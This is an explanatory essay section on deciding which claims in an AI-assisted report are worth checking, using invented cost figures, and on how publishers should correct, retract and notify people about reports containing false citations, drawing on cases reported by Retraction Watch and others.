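Few people have time to check every claim in a long report. A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check

As an example with invented figures, suppose a policy report has 100 claims, ten of them critical, and 5% of the critical claims and 5% of the others are unsupported. Checking a claim takes a person six minutes at $60 an hour, so each check costs $6. Checking catches 80% of errors. A wrong critical claim would cost $5,000, and any other wrong claim would cost $100.

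Checking a critical claim costs $6 and is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200. Checking one of the other 90 claims is worth only $4, so the person should skip it unless there is a reason to doubt the claim.

An automatic verifier can provide that reason. Suppose it costs three cents per claim, catches half of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 11 of the 90 claims, and about 21% of those would be unsupported.

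| Claims | Chance of being unsupported | Value of a check | Worth $6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5% | $200 | Yes |
| Other, before the verifier runs | 5% | $4 | No |
| Other, flagged | 21% | $17 | Yes |
| Other, not flagged | 2.8% | $2 | No |

The person would check about 21 claims in two hours. The total cost is about $128, compared with $600 for checking all 100 by hand.

The result depends on the 5% error rate, so it is sensible to check a small random sample of the unflagged claims too. If several fail, the 5% figure is too low and more checks are worthwhile. A failed claim is also a reason to check others based on the same source.

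The loss is the hardest figure to estimate. It should include harm to people other than the publisher, or the rule will lead to too few checks. If a claim is of little interest to readers, deleting it may be better than checking it or risking an error.

### When checking costs more than the assistant saved

Suppose a person would need 12 hours to write the same policy report, and the assistant reduces this to one hour of instructions and editing, saving 11 hours. The two hours of selective checking would reduce the saving to nine hours, while checking all 100 claims would take ten hours and reduce it to one. If each check took more than 6.6 minutes, checking every claim would take longer than the 11 hours saved.

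Some checks take much longer than that. The experts in Huang and colleagues' study spent about 25 minutes per claim comparing reports with the wider literature. At that pace, checking 100 claims would take about 42 hours, so a specialist might finish sooner by reading the main papers and writing the report without an assistant.

This comparison is slightly biased against the assistant, because people misrepresent sources too and their drafts also need checking. But a person who writes from the sources has already read them, while someone checking an assistant's report often has to open each one for the first time. The assistant saves the most time when the report has few critical claims and the checker already knows the sources.

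### Correcting or withdrawing a report

Some errors will get through. When someone reports one, the publisher should find out how it got in and whether there are others. Disability Studies Quarterly did this when a reader wrote, two weeks after an article was published, to say that it cited a paper the reader had never written. The editors confirmed this, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. They then went through the article's history to see when the false citations had appeared.

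Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist whose preprint a dental journal cited in garbled form, told Naddaf and Quill that publishers should promptly issue an expression of concern to warn readers that a paper may be unreliable, and then decide whether to correct or retract it. The ethicist Mohammad Hosseini thinks a journal must publish a correction even if the false citation doesn't affect the findings.

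A useful notice quotes the wrong statement, gives the right one and states whether any conclusion changes. It should also say what else the publisher has rechecked. For the insomnia report, it might read:

"In the version of 3 March, we said that the course helped adults fall asleep 19 minutes sooner. The trial included only adults with chronic insomnia, so we no longer recommend the course for people without it. We have rechecked the other six claims based on this trial and found no errors."

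The Australian government's note on Deloitte's review was much less helpful. It mentioned only corrections to references and footnotes, so readers couldn't tell from it whether a statement they had relied on was wrong.

A correction is enough when the author can explain the error and the conclusions hold without the false claim. The publisher should withdraw the report if a main conclusion depends on the claim, or if nobody can vouch for the rest of the report. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the higher-education journal's editorial after the editors who wrote it could not explain how the errors got there, which may be an example of the second reason.

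Disability Studies Quarterly's decision to retract an article over false citations is harder to judge. Only six of the 117 footnotes were false, and the article had not contained them before peer review, so its argument might have survived their removal. But the author had added references without checking that they existed, which gave the editors a reason to distrust the others. A company could reasonably correct a similar internal report instead of withdrawing it, provided that someone had rechecked every source and not just confirmed that it existed.

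The editorial took about six months to retract, and publishers had done nothing about most of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a pharmacy journal that, after a year, had not updated a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders.

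### Whom to tell

Readers who have already used a report may never look at it again, so a notice on the publisher's website won't reach them. The publisher should write to everyone it sent the report to and to anyone known to have cited it. This is only possible if someone has kept a list of recipients.

Papers that cite a faulty paper may repeat its errors. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz says some of the 18 fake references in the article on urinary surgery have already spread to other papers and to systematic reviews that inform medical care. Correcting only the original article would leave the fake references in those later papers and reviews.

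People named in false citations should also be told. Disability Studies Quarterly wrote to all six scholars it had falsely cited, including Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor's email of 31 March explained the false citation, apologised and told Richardson about the retraction. She called the editor's approach "exceptionally thoughtful and caring" and suspected that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

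Telling authors about false citations of their work is useful as well as courteous. Authors know what they have written, so they can spot a fake at once, and those who know that one is circulating can look out for copies. Cabanac discovered the garbled citation of his preprint through a Google Scholar alert, and the reader who wrote to Disability Studies Quarterly recognised a false citation of their own work.

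The correction should also appear at the top of the original web page and in any downloadable file. People who follow an old link and AI assistants that find the report in a search can easily miss a notice on a separate page.
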